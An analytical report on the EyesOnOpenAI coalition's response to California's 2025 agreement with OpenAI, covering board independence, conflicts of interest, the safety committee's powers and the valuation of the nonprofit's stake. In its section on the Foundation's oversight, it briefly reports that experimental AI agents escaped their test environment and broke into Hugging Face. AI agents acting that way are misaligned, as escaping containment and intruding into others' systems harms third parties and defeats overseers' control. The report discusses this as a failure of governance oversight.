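# The EyesOnOpenAI coalition's response to California's agreement with OpenAI and the October 2025 recapitalization

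## The coalition, the October 2025 agreement and the coalition's first verdict

EyesOnOpenAI is a coalition of California nonprofits, foundations and labor groups formed to contest the corporate restructuring of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity, and since 2019 it has run its business through a for-profit company that the charity controls. On 28 October 2025 it completed what it called a recapitalization. The for-profit became a public benefit corporation (PBC), a company that must pursue a stated public benefit as well as consider its shareholders, and the charity took the name OpenAI Foundation. A day earlier California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, whose office supervises charities in the state, had agreed in a memorandum of understanding (MOU) not to object.

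The coalition commended Bonta for listening and for showing a commitment to enforcing fiduciary duties (the duties of loyalty and care that directors owe) and addressing conflicts of interest. It remained concerned about the nonprofit's lack of independence and the valuation of OpenAI's assets. This wording comes from a summary in the *News Round-Up* of the San Francisco Foundation, one of the coalition's leading members. A search did not find the full text of the coalition's 28 October statement, so this account of its verdict relies on that summary and on what members told reporters.

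Those members were blunter. Judith Bell, the San Francisco Foundation's chief impact officer, spoke of "a bazillion conflicts of interest" to CalMatters, in a report that LAist published as *OpenAI just cut a deal with California*. Orson Aguilar, who heads the advocacy nonprofit LatinoProsperity, told the same reporter that the nonprofit was still under the influence of the company it supposedly oversees. These remarks contain none of the summary's praise, and they are not statements by the coalition as a whole.

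### Who belongs to it

The campaign formed after November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired chief executive Sam Altman and then rehired him. As OpenAI explored structures that could weaken or end nonprofit control, nonprofit leaders, civil-rights groups, labor advocates and foundations organized to oppose the change, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026). In December 2024, OpenAI announced a specific plan in which a new public benefit corporation (PBC) would run the business, while the nonprofit would hire its own staff and do charitable work in fields such as health care and education.

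On 29 January 2025, the heads of 27 organizations wrote to Bonta asking for an investigation and a guarantee that no conversion would go ahead until OpenAI's charitable assets had been properly valued and reserved for public benefit (San Francisco Foundation, *Coalition Requests Attorney General Action to Protect OpenAI’s Charitable Assets*, 2025). The letter is misdated 2024. The coalition got its name later. Encode (2025), an advocacy group, still called the coalition "newly-named" in August, when it helped organize an open letter demanding more transparency from OpenAI.

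Counts of the membership vary. The April 2025 petition has 62 lines of signatures, with one housing group listed twice. The coalition counted "over 50" organizations in the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026), while the Chronicle of Philanthropy counted more than 60. Members include big California grantmakers (the California Endowment, the James Irvine Foundation and the San Francisco Foundation), the Teamsters' state public affairs council, a food workers' union, a home-care workers' union and many small community groups. Aguilar and Bell do much of the public speaking, as do Catherine Bracy, founder of the nonprofit TechEquity, and Teri Olle, director of Economic Security California.

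### What the coalition asked for in April 2025

On 9 April the coalition followed its letter with a formal petition, which would oblige Bonta to respond, according to Bloomberg Law's *Block OpenAI For-Profit Conversion, California Petitioners Urge* (2025). According to the San Francisco Foundation's press release, *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets*, the petition demanded that Bonta halt the conversion until he had calculated the full market value of the nonprofit's assets and directed OpenAI to transfer that value to independent nonprofits serving the public interest.

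The petitioners made stricter demands in the full text, the San Francisco Foundation's *Petition for Attorney General Action to Protect the Charitable Nature* (2025). They wanted an investigation with forensic accounting, then a lawsuit to block the restructuring. They also wanted the valuation to include the nonprofit's right to control OpenAI and to be at least $97.4 billion, which Elon Musk, an OpenAI cofounder turned competitor, and other investors had bid for the assets in February. The recipients could be new or existing charities, provided they were independent of OpenAI's managers and investors. Under that wording, some of the petitioners' own institutions could in principle have benefited.

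The petitioners argued that a California charity holds its assets in trust for its stated purpose, and that the attorney general enforces the trust. They conceded that when OpenAI moved staff and technology into a for-profit subsidiary in 2019, the arrangement was "technically acceptable" because the nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary. But in November 2023 the board used that control to dismiss Altman, and people with money at stake got the decision reversed and directors replaced. The petitioners argued that a board that cannot enforce such a decision cannot protect charitable property, and that the December 2024 plan would have removed even its formal authority. They concluded that the property should go to someone who can protect it. They treated the nonprofit's control as something OpenAI should pay for, and did not ask Bonta to make sure the nonprofit kept it.

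### OpenAI's reply, and the subpoenas

On 5 May OpenAI dropped the central feature of its December plan and announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. Ten days later its lawyers answered the petition in a 13-page letter to Bonta, *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action to Protect the Charitable Nature* (2025). They wrote that no "conversion" was under way, since the nonprofit would appoint the PBC's directors and could remove them. They said that the charitable assets consisted mainly of the nonprofit's equity in the for-profit, that nobody had diverted those assets, and that the 2019 transfer had been made at fair value, based on an independent valuation. The letter also argued that tax law allows charities to own businesses, as the Mozilla Foundation owns the company behind the Firefox browser. The lawyers concluded that the petitioners' remedies no longer applied, because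 there was no plan left to block and no change of control to value.

This is a strong answer to a petition against the December plan, because OpenAI had just abandoned the part the petitioners attacked hardest. It is weaker on the board's dismissal of Altman in 2023. The lawyers attributed his return to support from virtually all employees and pointed to five new independent directors and better governance rules. None of that explains why the old board's only use of its power to dismiss a chief executive failed.

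The coalition did not treat the reversal as a win. It met with Bonta in May and wrote again in June. Nonprofit Quarterly reported that the coalition had revised its demand and wanted Bonta to have the assets unrelated to OpenAI's commercial operations valued and moved to a fully independent nonprofit, whose board would also monitor the commercial side. The coalition was now asking for less property than in the April petition, but more continuing oversight.

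OpenAI served subpoenas on at least seven nonprofit critics as part of its litigation with Musk, suggesting that they had some connection to him. The recipients called the demands overly broad and a form of intimidation, according to an NBC News report that appears in the San Francisco Foundation's *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). The San Francisco Foundation was itself a target, and the Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that OpenAI sought internal communications about organizing and funding. The petition used Musk's bid as a price floor, and OpenAI's lawyers had complained in May that its arguments echoed those of competitors, but a shared argument is weak evidence of a tie to Musk.

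In December, PICO California, a faith-based organizing network in the coalition, won $450,000 from an OpenAI Foundation grant fund. Its director said it would stay in the coalition and keep pressing for more.

### The structure that OpenAI completed

The Foundation controls OpenAI Group PBC, which runs the business. In *Built to benefit everyone*, OpenAI board chair Taylor (2025) put the Foundation's equity at about $130 billion and wrote that it would receive more shares if the company reached a valuation milestone. The Foundation holds roughly 26% of the company, Microsoft holds about 27%, and employees and other investors own the rest. Under the 2019 arrangement, investors' returns were capped and anything above the cap went to the nonprofit. Now all shareholders share in the returns in proportion to their stakes.

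The Foundation's power comes from its Class N stock, which carries the right to appoint and remove the PBC's directors and is separate from its 26% stake. In theory, the Foundation could sell most of its ordinary shares and keep control, or give up the Class N stock and keep its wealth. Despite its name, it is legally a public charity, not a private foundation, so it is exempt from the rule that makes most large foundations pay out 5% of their assets each year.

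### What the memorandum contains

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) has 28 numbered paragraphs over six pages. Paragraph 2 gives the Foundation's board the sole power to appoint PBC directors, and a power to remove them, for as long as the Foundation holds Class N stock. Only that board can decide to give up the stock. Paragraph 7 lists six acts for which the PBC needs the Foundation's prior written approval, including rewriting its public benefit clause, selling itself or its material assets, and creating new shares that vote on directors (with exceptions for one class of stock).

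The "sole" power covers appointing directors but not removing them. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) pointed out that, under OpenAI's corporate filings, the PBC's shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, up to a third of the board in any twelve months.

Under paragraph 3, the PBC has the same mission as the nonprofit, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Sharing the mission does not by itself give it priority, because directors of a Delaware PBC ordinarily balance the mission against the interests of shareholders and other people the company affects.

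Paragraph 8 removes that balancing for safety and security matters, on which the PBC's directors must consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests. Paragraph 9 places the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) under the Foundation's board and promises it, by contract, an effective right to approve the company's safety-related actions. The committee's chair cannot sit on the PBC's board but may observe all the board's meetings (paragraph 10). The first chair is Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University. Paragraph 11 confirms that the committee can halt a model's release even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.

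These four paragraphs are the firmest part of the document, but they are weak on the scope of the committee's authority. Paragraph 9 defines that authority by reference to a September 2024 board resolution and "current practice". Nearly a year after the deal, Not For Private Gain (2026) was still asking OpenAI to publish the resolution.

The remaining terms concern Bonta's access to information. The PBC must publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year (paragraph 17). Members of one of the Foundation's board committees will be available to meet Bonta's office twice a year, and senior company staff every quarter (paragraph 18). Under paragraph 19, the Foundation must give 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control, a change of mission, a material weakening of the Class N rights or a move of either headquarters out of California. Bonta can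 hire experts to review any of these notices at the Foundation's expense. The paragraph gives him time and information but no veto, so he would have to use his general powers over charities to stop a transaction.

In the agreement, OpenAI made a set of representations, and in paragraph 22 Bonta promised in return not to object to the recapitalization, provided, among other conditions, that what OpenAI had told him was complete. The agreement is not a court settlement, since Bonta had not sued, and it makes no finding on whether OpenAI broke the law. The promise still has legal force. Disputes go to San Francisco Superior Court, and neither side can end the agreement without the other's written consent. Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, issued a parallel statement of no objection, which the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025)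 announced the day after the date on California's agreement.

### The April demands beside the October terms

| What the petitioners asked for | What they got | Result |
|---|---|---|
| An investigation with forensic accounting | Bonta's office reported a "robust investigation" lasting a year and a half; the MOU contains no accounting | Granted in part, and under way before the petition |
| A lawsuit to block the restructuring | A conditional promise not to object (22) | Refused |
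| A full valuation, counting the right of control | No valuation in the text; Bonta relied on the deal being fair or reasonable to the nonprofit financially (22) | Refused, as far as the text shows |
| Transfer of the assets to independent charities | The Foundation keeps both the equity and the Class N stock | Refused |
| Protection of the assets' charitable purpose | Directors must serve the mission (5, 6), and it alone counts on safety (8) | Granted in part |

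The coalition's verdict closely matches the MOU's terms. The coalition praised the provisions on fiduciary duties and conflicts of interest, and the MOU does restate the directors' duties (5) and require both conflict-of-interest policies (16) and annual training for directors who sit on both boards (21). The coalition's two complaints were about independence and valuation, its main demands in April, and the MOU met neither demand. In a statement quoted in the San Francisco Foundation's round-up, Bell called the coalition's requests "clear and consistent". The MOU does make a small concession on independence by requiring that, within a year, a second director serve only on the nonprofit's board (14).

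Bonta described the agreement more favorably. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), he said the concessions would ensure that charitable assets go to their intended purpose. The MOU supports that claim if the Foundation's directors can be trusted to hold the assets, but the coalition's central argument was that they could not be.

### Whether the pressure kept the nonprofit in control

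The coalition probably deserves some credit for the reversal of 5 May, which came less than four weeks after its petition. OpenAI's lawyers told Bonta that the board had decided after "consultation with civic leaders" and talks with both attorneys general. Fortune reported in April that OpenAI needed Bonta's approval and had to finish restructuring by the end of the year to secure all of a $40 billion funding round. That deadline gave the attorneys general leverage. Bonta, an elected official, and OpenAI would both have found it hard to ignore a petition from fifty-odd California institutions.

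But the coalition was one of many critics. Fortune (2025) described critics ranging from regulators and AI safety advocates to competitors, and Musk had already sued. Delaware's review also predated the petition. Taylor credited the discussions with the attorneys general for several changes and did not mention any outside group. "Civic leaders" could as easily mean the advisers OpenAI had recruited to its own nonprofit commission that April.

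The coalition's petition complicates any claim that it influenced the outcome, because it asked for the assets to be moved out of OpenAI. A separate campaign, Not For Private Gain, pressed in April for the nonprofit to keep control. The coalition helped make the December plan politically difficult, but OpenAI then gave way on nonprofit control, which other critics had made their main demand.

### Two other verdicts

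In November 2025, Not For Private Gain called the outcome "a substantial improvement" over the December 2024 plan, though still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission. That plan would have given the nonprofit no say over safety and the attorneys general almost no oversight of the business. The group found the nonprofit's new powers a significant downgrade from the 2019 structure. By September 2026 it was describing the restructuring as "a major loss for the public," though it still valued the safety powers. The coalition's October 2025 verdict, at least as the San Francisco Foundation summarized it, put less weight on safety and more on who holds the money.

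Public Citizen, a national consumer advocacy group, gave the deal no credit. In *New OpenAI Restructuring Subordinating Nonprofit to For-profit is ‘Impermissible’*, its co-president Robert Weissman argued that nothing since November 2023 showed the nonprofit exerting control over the for-profit, and that the deal would entrench this lack of control. He wanted the two attorneys general to dissolve the nonprofit and give its resources, including the value of its controlling interest, to new charitable organizations. His proposal for the money was close to what the coalition had sought in April. But the coalition's October verdict, as summarized, did not call for dissolution, and it thanked one of the attorneys general Weissman was asking to undo the deal.

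## Whether the nonprofit is independent of the company it controls

Weissman denied that the nonprofit has any real control over OpenAI, but the coalition's main complaint is that Bonta secured the nonprofit's control of the company without securing its independence. The MOU gives the Foundation considerable legal control, since its board appoints the company's directors, can remove them and can stop a model's release. Independence depends on whether the people who hold that power are free of the company's interests when they decide how to use it.

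In its *OpenAI Report Card*, published a year after the deal, the coalition called this "a structural conflict of interest". Its argument has four steps:

1. Almost everyone on the Foundation's board also sits on the company's board.
2. People on both boards owe duties to both organizations, and those duties can conflict.
3. The MOU's safeguards leave that conflict in place.
4. So nobody can rely on the Foundation to overrule the company when the mission and the business diverge.

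Individual members have used more colorful language. Bell told the Chronicle of Philanthropy that the Foundation and the company are tied "not just at the hips but at the ankles", and Aguilar wondered whether the Foundation was "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk". Bell had earlier told CalMatters that the conflicts were especially worrying because the Foundation has to watch for such a wide range of harms, from effects on children to those on jobs.

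### Who sits on the two boards

The Foundation had eight directors at the time of the deal. OpenAI's *Our structure* lists them as Bret Taylor (chair), Sam Altman, Adam D'Angelo, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Zico Kolter, Paul Nakasone, Adebayo Ogunlesi and Nicole Seligman. All except Kolter also joined the company's board.

In July 2026 the OpenAI Foundation added David Vélez, founder of the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the financial company BNY, to both its own board and the company's. In September it appointed Paul Christiano to its own board only. He led alignment research (work on making AI systems act as people intend) at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. He now advises the US government body that evaluates advanced models and will recuse himself from OpenAI matters there.

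| Date | Foundation directors | Also on the company's board | Nonprofit-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| July 2026 | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| September 2026 | 11 | 9 | 2 |

The coalition's October 2026 count of two nonprofit-only directors out of eleven matches these announcements. If every director votes and a simple majority decides, those two, Kolter and Christiano, need the votes of four directors who also sit on the company's board. Kolter alone needed four such votes in October 2025 and five in July and August 2026, before Christiano joined.

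The overlap matters most for the Foundation's biggest power, which is to replace the company's directors at any time. Nine of the eleven people who would vote on a removal are also directors of the company.

Christiano's appointment also may not satisfy paragraph 14 of the MOU, which requires that within a year "at least one current NFP director" besides Kolter serve only on the nonprofit's board (NFP is the MOU's abbreviation for the nonprofit). A natural reading is that someone on the board in October 2025 would give up a seat at the company, and OpenAI likewise wrote that a second director would "transition" to the Foundation's board alone. Instead, all seven original overlapping directors kept both seats, and the Foundation added Christiano as a new director. But "current" could also mean current at the deadline, in which case Christiano could count. Delaware's version, as the Delaware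 Department of Justice summarized it, requires only that the nonprofit have at least two directors who are not on the company's board, and Christiano's appointment plainly satisfies that.

The coalition did not take up this point. Its *OpenAI Report Card* accepts that the appointment met the requirement but objects to the timing. The appointment came about seven weeks before the deadline, in the middle of an uproar over safety, and the coalition thought it looked like public relations. That seems the weaker complaint, because a company looking only for good publicity could have chosen someone who praised it more. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, and that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety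 practices.

### Whether the duties really conflict

OpenAI argues that the shared directors don't face conflicting loyalties because the Foundation and the company have the same mission. On its structure page, OpenAI says the two share directors so that the mission and commercial success advance together and "to avoid fragmented governance". Taylor argued that their financial interests also align, because the better the company does, the more the Foundation's shares are worth and the more it can spend on philanthropy.

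This argument has some merit, because parent organizations often put their own people on a subsidiary's board, and a director who hears the company's plans early can object early. But the Foundation is an unusual parent because other investors own about 74% of the company, and the company's directors ordinarily have to weigh those investors' interests. The Foundation can also stay informed without shared directors. Kolter and Christiano attend the company's board meetings as non-voting observers, and paragraph 10 entitles Kolter, as the safety committee's chair, to the information that the company's directors regularly get.

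The alignment argument also holds only while the mission and the share price favor the same decisions, and independence matters when they conflict. Paragraph 5 requires the Foundation's directors to act in furtherance of the mission, but nine of them also sit on the company's board, where they must balance the mission against stockholders' returns. Paragraph 8 removes that balancing on safety and security, so the two sets of duties match there, at least on paper, but they can diverge on other matters. Under paragraph 13, for example, the company must give the Foundation whatever staff, technology and research access it reasonably needs, free of charge, and investors would presumably want to keep the cost low. The Foundation's board has the final say in any disagreement, which favors the charity, but most of the people deciding would also be directors of the company.

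Taylor's point about the shares also counts against OpenAI. Because most of the Foundation's wealth is company stock, even a board made up entirely of outsiders would have a reason to be lenient with the company. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported in January 2026 that the coalition planned to press the Foundation to diversify, in case AI valuations fell. Selling shares would also make the Foundation more independent without reducing its control of the company.

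### What the safeguards cover

Paragraph 15 of the California Attorney General's agreement requires a majority of directors on the company's board, rather than the nonprofit's, to be independent, which mostly means independent of management. Independent directors cannot be employees or managers, and they must have no relationship that could compromise their judgment "in the determination of the PBC Board", so the company's board decides who qualifies.

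OpenAI lists Taylor and D'Angelo as independent. Taylor is chief executive of Sierra, an AI company that the coalition describes as an OpenAI "Frontier Partner", and D'Angelo holds equity in one of OpenAI's suppliers. Not For Private Gain (2026) pointed out that Vélez and Vince both run companies that are OpenAI customers, prominent enough to be profiled on its website. A director can therefore pass the test in paragraph 15 without being independent in the coalition's sense, though these ties don't show that any of the four has exercised bad judgment.

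Paragraph 16 requires conflict-of-interest policies and three committees made up only of independent directors (for audit and risk, pay, and nominations and governance), but the committees belong to the company. Paragraph 21 requires annual training on putting the charity first, yet one of the trainers is the company's own chief compliance officer, alongside outside counsel. The training can remind directors of their conflicts but does not remove them. Neither paragraph itself requires directors to recuse themselves when the Foundation votes on company business, though the conflict policies might. Not For Private Gain calls on OpenAI to disclose how directors have handled their dual loyalties and whether the nonprofit's board has its own lawyers.

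Only paragraphs 10 and 14 remove the overlap, and they do so for just two people, both of whom sit on the Safety and Security Committee. The MOU therefore puts its most independent directors where paragraph 8 already excludes financial interests. On financial questions, which the coalition cares about most, they are outnumbered nine to two.

### Whether the Foundation has overruled the company

The best evidence against the coalition's position comes from Kolter's testimony in *Musk v. Altman*. According to Not For Private Gain, Kolter said that the committee had twice formally requested delays to models, that its requests for more data had delayed models on many other occasions, and that it had met no pushback. Kolter was then the only nonprofit director without a seat on the company's board, so a committee whose other members all sat on both boards was evidently still able to delay products.

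It is hard to judge how much this shows, because the reasons for the delays and their timing are not public. A lack of pushback could mean that the company respects the committee, or that the requests were easy to meet. The testimony also covers only safety, so it gives no reason to expect the same firmness about a share sale or a supply contract.

The committee's record looks worse after July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that experimental AI agents had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about earlier containment failures. It noted that the nonprofit had no chief executive and found no public evidence that it had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. In November, California Attorney General Bonta sued. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction,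 Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the Foundation as a defendant alongside the company and alleges an internal culture that put growth and rapid development above safety.

If Bonta proves that, he will have shown that oversight failed in the one area where directors may consider only the mission, but not that the overlapping boards caused the failure. Part-time directors with no staff could miss the same warnings even if they had never sat on the company's board. For safety, the lack of staff may matter more than the number of nonprofit-only directors, and the coalition does not address that in its argument about overlap.

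Two of the coalition's members have described the Foundation's power differently when addressing investors. In *We got California to intervene about OpenAI’s corporate switch from nonprofit status*, Aguilar and Bracy (2026) warned them that a nonprofit legally bound to put its mission ahead of the share price has almost complete control over who sits on the company's board. If the Foundation simply did what Altman wanted, investors would have little to fear from it. Both descriptions can be true if the Foundation's power is real, its present board is unlikely to use it, and a court or regulator might one day force it to. This is probably what Aguilar and Bracy mean, since they predict a "legal reckoning".

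### The health-insurer model and its price

The coalition's preferred model comes from California in the 1990s, when nonprofit health insurers became for-profit companies. CalMatters gives the example of Blue Cross of California, which moved assets into a for-profit subsidiary and then gave more than $3 billion in stock to two foundations. The conversions of that period created the California Health Care Foundation, the California Wellness Foundation and the California Endowment, which is now a member of the coalition. Each foundation was governed separately from the insurer that funded it.

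In an interview with the Chronicle of Philanthropy, Bell drew from those cases the principle that charitable assets belong to the public, not to founders or executives, and need independent governance to protect them. In Bell's view, the OpenAI deal preserved the assets on paper but left them tied to the company by shared leadership and financial dependence, ties the insurer deals had deliberately avoided.

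The precedent is a good one for protecting money, but a separate foundation would not necessarily control the company. A health foundation can pursue its purpose through grants, whoever runs the insurer. The OpenAI Foundation's purpose is to ensure that AGI benefits everyone, which depends heavily on how the company builds and releases its models. A separate foundation with $130 billion in shares and no Class N stock could fund a great deal of safety research, but it could not stop a release. Giving up the present board's powers would matter little if the board would never use them against the company, but Kolter's testimony suggests that they have some practical value.

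Bonta could in principle have sought both control and independence for the Foundation, by letting it keep the Class N stock and requiring most of its directors to stay off the company's board. Observers have compared OpenAI's arrangement to that of the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a Danish foundation that controls pharmaceutical companies. Critics told the Chronicle that the Danish foundation's board, unlike OpenAI's, is fully independent. If they are right, a charity can control a large company without the two sharing directors.

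The temporary nonprofit commission that OpenAI itself convened in 2025 also recommended a clearer separation between the charitable mission and commercial imperatives. One member, Robert Ross, had helped lead the conversion that created the California Endowment, and he spoke of an "epic struggle between mission and profit" inside OpenAI. A separate board would bring the fragmented governance that OpenAI wants to avoid, because the nonprofit would be more likely to disagree with its subsidiary. The coalition wants a separate board for that reason.

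### The Cerebras contract

The coalition has also alleged personal financial conflicts of interest. About two months after the MOU, OpenAI signed a contract for computing capacity with Cerebras Systems, an AI chip maker. The coalition values the contract at $20 billion, while The American Bazaar put it at $10 billion in January 2026. According to the coalition, Altman, D'Angelo and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, all personally hold equity in Cerebras.

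Later in May 2026, after its letter of 6 May asking Bonta to revisit the deal, the coalition wrote to him about Cerebras. Russell, in *OpenAI skeptics ask Calif. AG Bonta to investigate execs' ties*, reported that the letter called the stakes "evidence of self-dealing". It also named Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI cofounder who has left the company. The coalition argued that the holdings triggered both OpenAI's own disclosure policy and the approval procedures in section 5233 of California's Corporations Code. It made three requests of Bonta:

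- investigate the contract, and whether OpenAI had withheld details from his office;
- compel OpenAI to produce documents bearing on the alleged conflicts;
- reaffirm that OpenAI's current structure is strong enough to provide oversight of its executives.

Russell's article includes no reply from OpenAI. The company had also not responded when CalMatters asked in October 2025 for more detail about safeguards for the Foundation's independence.

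Section 5233 covers a nonprofit public benefit corporation's transactions in which one of its directors has a material financial interest. Such a transaction can stand if, among other conditions, it is fair to the charity and the disinterested directors approved it beforehand knowing the facts. The attorney general can approve or challenge these transactions, as Hoodline (2026) noted in its account of the letter.

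The section probably does not apply to this contract. The OpenAI nonprofit is a Delaware corporation, and under the internal affairs doctrine, a corporation's directors' duties are normally governed by the law of the state where it is incorporated. The coalition's 2025 petition argued that the doctrine did not apply, and OpenAI (2025) expressly did not address the question in its reply. The MOU asserts Bonta's authority to supervise out-of-state charities that hold assets in California, but paragraph 5 defines the directors' duties by Delaware law. Bonta can therefore investigate, but he may not be able to apply the standard the coalition wants.

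Even if California law applies, the section covers only transactions to which the charity is a party, and OpenAI does business through the company. The coalition would have to show that a subsidiary's contract counts as the nonprofit's own. Of the four investors the coalition named, only Altman and D'Angelo are directors of the Foundation, so the section would not cover Brockman's stake.

None of this shows that the contract was proper. Delaware has its own rules for deals in which directors have an interest, and paragraph 16 of the MOU requires robust conflict policies. The coalition's strongest request is probably the one about what OpenAI told Bonta, because his promise not to object depended on OpenAI having left out no material facts. If talks with Cerebras were already under way in October 2025 and OpenAI did not mention the stakes, that omission could matter more than section 5233.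 The documents could also show whether disinterested directors approved the purchase. They could have done so, since six of the Foundation's eight directors at the time were not among the investors the coalition named.

By October 2026 the coalition was describing "a pattern of self-dealing". Its *OpenAI Report Card* added Taylor's position at Sierra and Altman's stake of about $1.7 billion in Helion Energy, a fusion company that was in talks to sell power to OpenAI. According to the report card, Altman's holdings in roughly nine companies that do business with OpenAI total more than $2 billion. The House Oversight Committee has opened an investigation, and ten state attorneys general have asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to examine Altman's dealings before OpenAI sells shares to the public.

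Holdings like these create a motive, but they do not show that OpenAI overpaid or that the holders steered the contracts. They are also a separate problem from the overlapping boards, since a nonprofit-only director could own Cerebras shares too. Both problems affect enforcement. The Foundation's board can remove Altman, D'Angelo or Taylor from the company's board over any of these deals, but Taylor chairs the Foundation's board and the other two are members.

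## Whether the nonprofit received fair value

The coalition's other main complaint is about the price the nonprofit received in October 2025, when it exchanged its interest in OpenAI's old for-profit for shares in the new one. The coalition wants proof that the nonprofit got what it was owed, which requires comparing the value of what it gave up with the value of what it received. The value of what it received is now fairly well documented, but OpenAI has not disclosed enough for outsiders to work out the value of what it gave up. Whether the nonprofit will spend its wealth on its charitable purpose is a separate question, since full payment would not guarantee that it does.

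### What the nonprofit gave up

Under the 2019 structure, the nonprofit managed the business through its board, held a small stake in it and had a right to all profits above the investors' caps. OpenAI never disclosed the size of the stake. Not For Private Gain cites a Reuters report from November 2023 that put it at about 2%.

The right to profits above the caps is the hardest part to price. It would have paid nothing unless OpenAI made enough money to pay every investor up to the cap, but after that it could have paid an enormous amount. Suppose, for illustration, that the caps added up to $1 trillion and that OpenAI had a 10% chance of paying out $5 trillion, and otherwise paid out less than the caps. The right would then be worth 10% of $4 trillion, or $400 billion, before any discount for the wait. With a 1% chance, it would be worth $40 billion. An appraisal would therefore depend mostly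 on the odds of extreme success and on the caps, whose details OpenAI has not disclosed.

Not For Private Gain proposed comparing the value of the nonprofit's new holdings with the expected value of its old ones, using the financial projections OpenAI has shown investors. It said the new holdings were unlikely to be worth as much, and that any shortfall would be a loss for the public. The test is reasonable, even though investor projections tend to be optimistic. If OpenAI raised money by forecasting huge profits, it should not have used a lower forecast to price the nonprofit's share of them.

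The Foundation's control is harder to value. It kept the right to choose the company's directors through its Class N stock but gave up direct management of the business. An appraiser would have to value only the control it gave up.

### What it received

Taylor's figure of $130 billion for a stake of about 26% implies a company worth about $500 billion. The December 2024 plan would have given the nonprofit much less. Press reports in January 2025 put its proposed stake at about $30 billion, which Not For Private Gain calculated as 9% to 19% of the company, depending on the valuation. The increase suggests that the earlier proposal was low, but it does not show that 26% was enough.

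The Foundation also received a warrant, a right to additional shares if the value of the PBC's shares rises at least tenfold within 15 years. From a starting value of $500 billion, the company would have to reach about $5 trillion, or more if it issues new shares. The warrant partly replaces the old right to above-cap profits, since both pay only if OpenAI does extraordinarily well. Not For Private Gain objected that the deadline gives the nonprofit a reason to favor speed, which could bias the Safety and Security Committee's decisions about releases. Under paragraph 8 of the MOU, the committee must ignore stockholders' financial interests, but the Foundation still has that incentive.

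OpenAI has not announced how many shares the warrant covers, but a tax filing gives some indication. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that the Foundation held about $140.2 billion in equity and rights to about $26.8 billion in OpenAI shares at the end of 2025. It had about $14 million on hand at the start of that year. IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese account of the same report, describes the holdings as equity and warrants. It is unclear whether $26.8 billion is the warrant's estimated current value or the value of the shares the Foundation would receive if OpenAI met the condition.

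The company's value has since risen sharply. In November 2026 OpenAI was reportedly raising $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). An undiluted 26% would be worth $325 billion at that price. The real figure is probably lower, because every sale of new shares reduces the Foundation's percentage, and the MOU does not guarantee that the Foundation will keep 26%. The November round alone would cut 26% by only about a quarter of a point, but if all the rounds since October 2025 had reduced the stake to 20%, it would be worth $250 billion. Dilution is not necessarily a loss, since new investors pay for their shares.

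### What the coalition's figures measure

| Date | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | About $30 billion | The nonprofit's reported stake under the December 2024 plan |
| February 2025 | $97.4 billion | The bid by Musk and other investors for the nonprofit's assets |
| April 2025 | Up to $300 billion | The coalition's figure for OpenAI's charitable assets, with no basis given |
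| October 2025 | About $130 billion | OpenAI's figure for the 26% stake, without the warrant |
| December 2025 | About $167 billion | Equity and share rights in the tax filing |
| May 2026 | At least $180 billion | The coalition's figure for the nonprofit's assets, with no basis given |
| September 2026 | Close to $200 billion | Not For Private Gain's figure for the equity stake |
| November 2026 | Up to $325 billion | 26% of $1.25 trillion, before dilution |

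The Economic Security Project's press release *Over 50 Organizations Call on CA AG Rob Bonta* (2025) announced the coalition's April 2025 petition. Its headline figure was "up to $300 billion", but in the same release Fred Blackwell, chief executive of the San Francisco Foundation, said "over $300 billion", which makes the figure a minimum instead of a maximum. OpenAI had reportedly been seeking funding at a valuation of $340 billion that January, so the coalition's figure looks like the value of the entire company. Microsoft and other investors had a claim to part of that value, up to their caps. The $300 billion figure is defensible as an upper limit, but it is not an estimate of what the nonprofit owned.

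The figure of at least $180 billion comes from the description of the coalition at the end of its May 2026 release, published by the Economic Security Project. If a 26% stake is worth $180 billion, the whole company is worth about $690 billion, so the coalition had probably just updated the value of the Foundation's existing stake. If so, the figure doesn't show that the nonprofit was underpaid, because a rising share price makes the stake more valuable regardless of how large a stake the nonprofit should have received.

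### Whether anyone independent checked the price

In July 2026 two of the coalition's members, Aguilar and Bracy, wrote that "no independent appraiser confirmed" that the Foundation received fair value for the assets it gave up. The best evidence against this claim comes from Delaware. According to the Delaware Department of Justice, Attorney General Kathy Jennings retained the investment bank Moelis & Company as an independent financial adviser to analyze the proposed transaction. One of her three stated aims was fair treatment of the nonprofit, including financially. Bloomberg Tax's *Delaware AG Seeking Bank to Advise on OpenAI Restructuring* (2025), published before Jennings had hired a bank, relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the bank would help complete an independent valuation of OpenAI's assets.

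Jennings's announcement contains no valuation and does not report what Moelis concluded. Moelis probably did not tell her that the price was unfair, since she issued a statement of no objection after the review. However, the public cannot check Moelis's assumptions.

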